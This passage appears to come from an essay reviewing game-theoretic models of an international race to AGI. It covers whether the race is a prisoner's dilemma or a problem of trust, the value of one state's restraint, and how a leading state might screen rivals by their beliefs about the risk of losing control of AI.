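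The difference from Roussel and colleagues' model is whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. In their model it can, because a state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. Restraint also has some value in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, because a company that pauses benefits from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. But both companies may still race even if safety research is almost as fast as AI development.

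Restraint seems most likely to matter when only two states are near the frontier of AI development and each can see what the other is doing. If there are several secret projects, a government could reasonably conclude that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a problem of trust, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, because winning it could be as dangerous as losing.

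Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust. In their model, two countries each develop AI at a careful or an accelerated pace. Let F be the value of reaching AGI first, S the value of being second, x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and L the loss to both if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(F − S) is larger than L, and a problem of trust if it is smaller.

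For example, suppose a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one, and being first is worth 100 more than being second. A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the shared loss is 20, both accelerate. If it is 40, each stays careful as long as it trusts the other to do so. Both can still end up accelerating however large the loss is, because once one country accelerates, the other adds no further danger by doing the same.

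Cooperation that is easy to sustain while AGI seems distant can also break down as AGI gets closer. In a version where the race lasts many rounds, careful development has to bring extra returns each round to outweigh the temptation to defect, which is 30 − 20 = 10. The extra return has to be above about 1.1 a round if there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and above 10 if that chance falls to 50%.

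Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they would sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. Decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the chance to strike first each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse or loss of control.

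Both sides may also prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the chance of disaster is very low, according to a comment on the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. A state that refused a pause would then be honestly expressing its preference.

Screening is of little use if both states see the race the same way. If both see a prisoner's dilemma, both are defectors, and an offer that keeps defectors out keeps everyone out. If both see a problem of trust, both are cooperators and mainly need reassurance about each other. An offer can separate them only if they disagree, for instance if one puts the shared loss at 20 and the other at 40. In that example, their ambitions might be identical, and the leader would be trying to find out how dangerous each thinks AI is.

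A government's beliefs about the risk of losing control of AI may be easier to screen for than its ambition. A government that fears losing control gives up little by stopping its riskiest training runs and gains from outside checks on its rival's, while one that thinks the danger is imaginary gives up what it sees as its best chance of winning. The leader could therefore ask for strict limits on those runs and offer in return joint work on controlling AI, which the worried government would value more. The leader would still need inspectors good enough to stop an unworried government from signing and then racing in secret.
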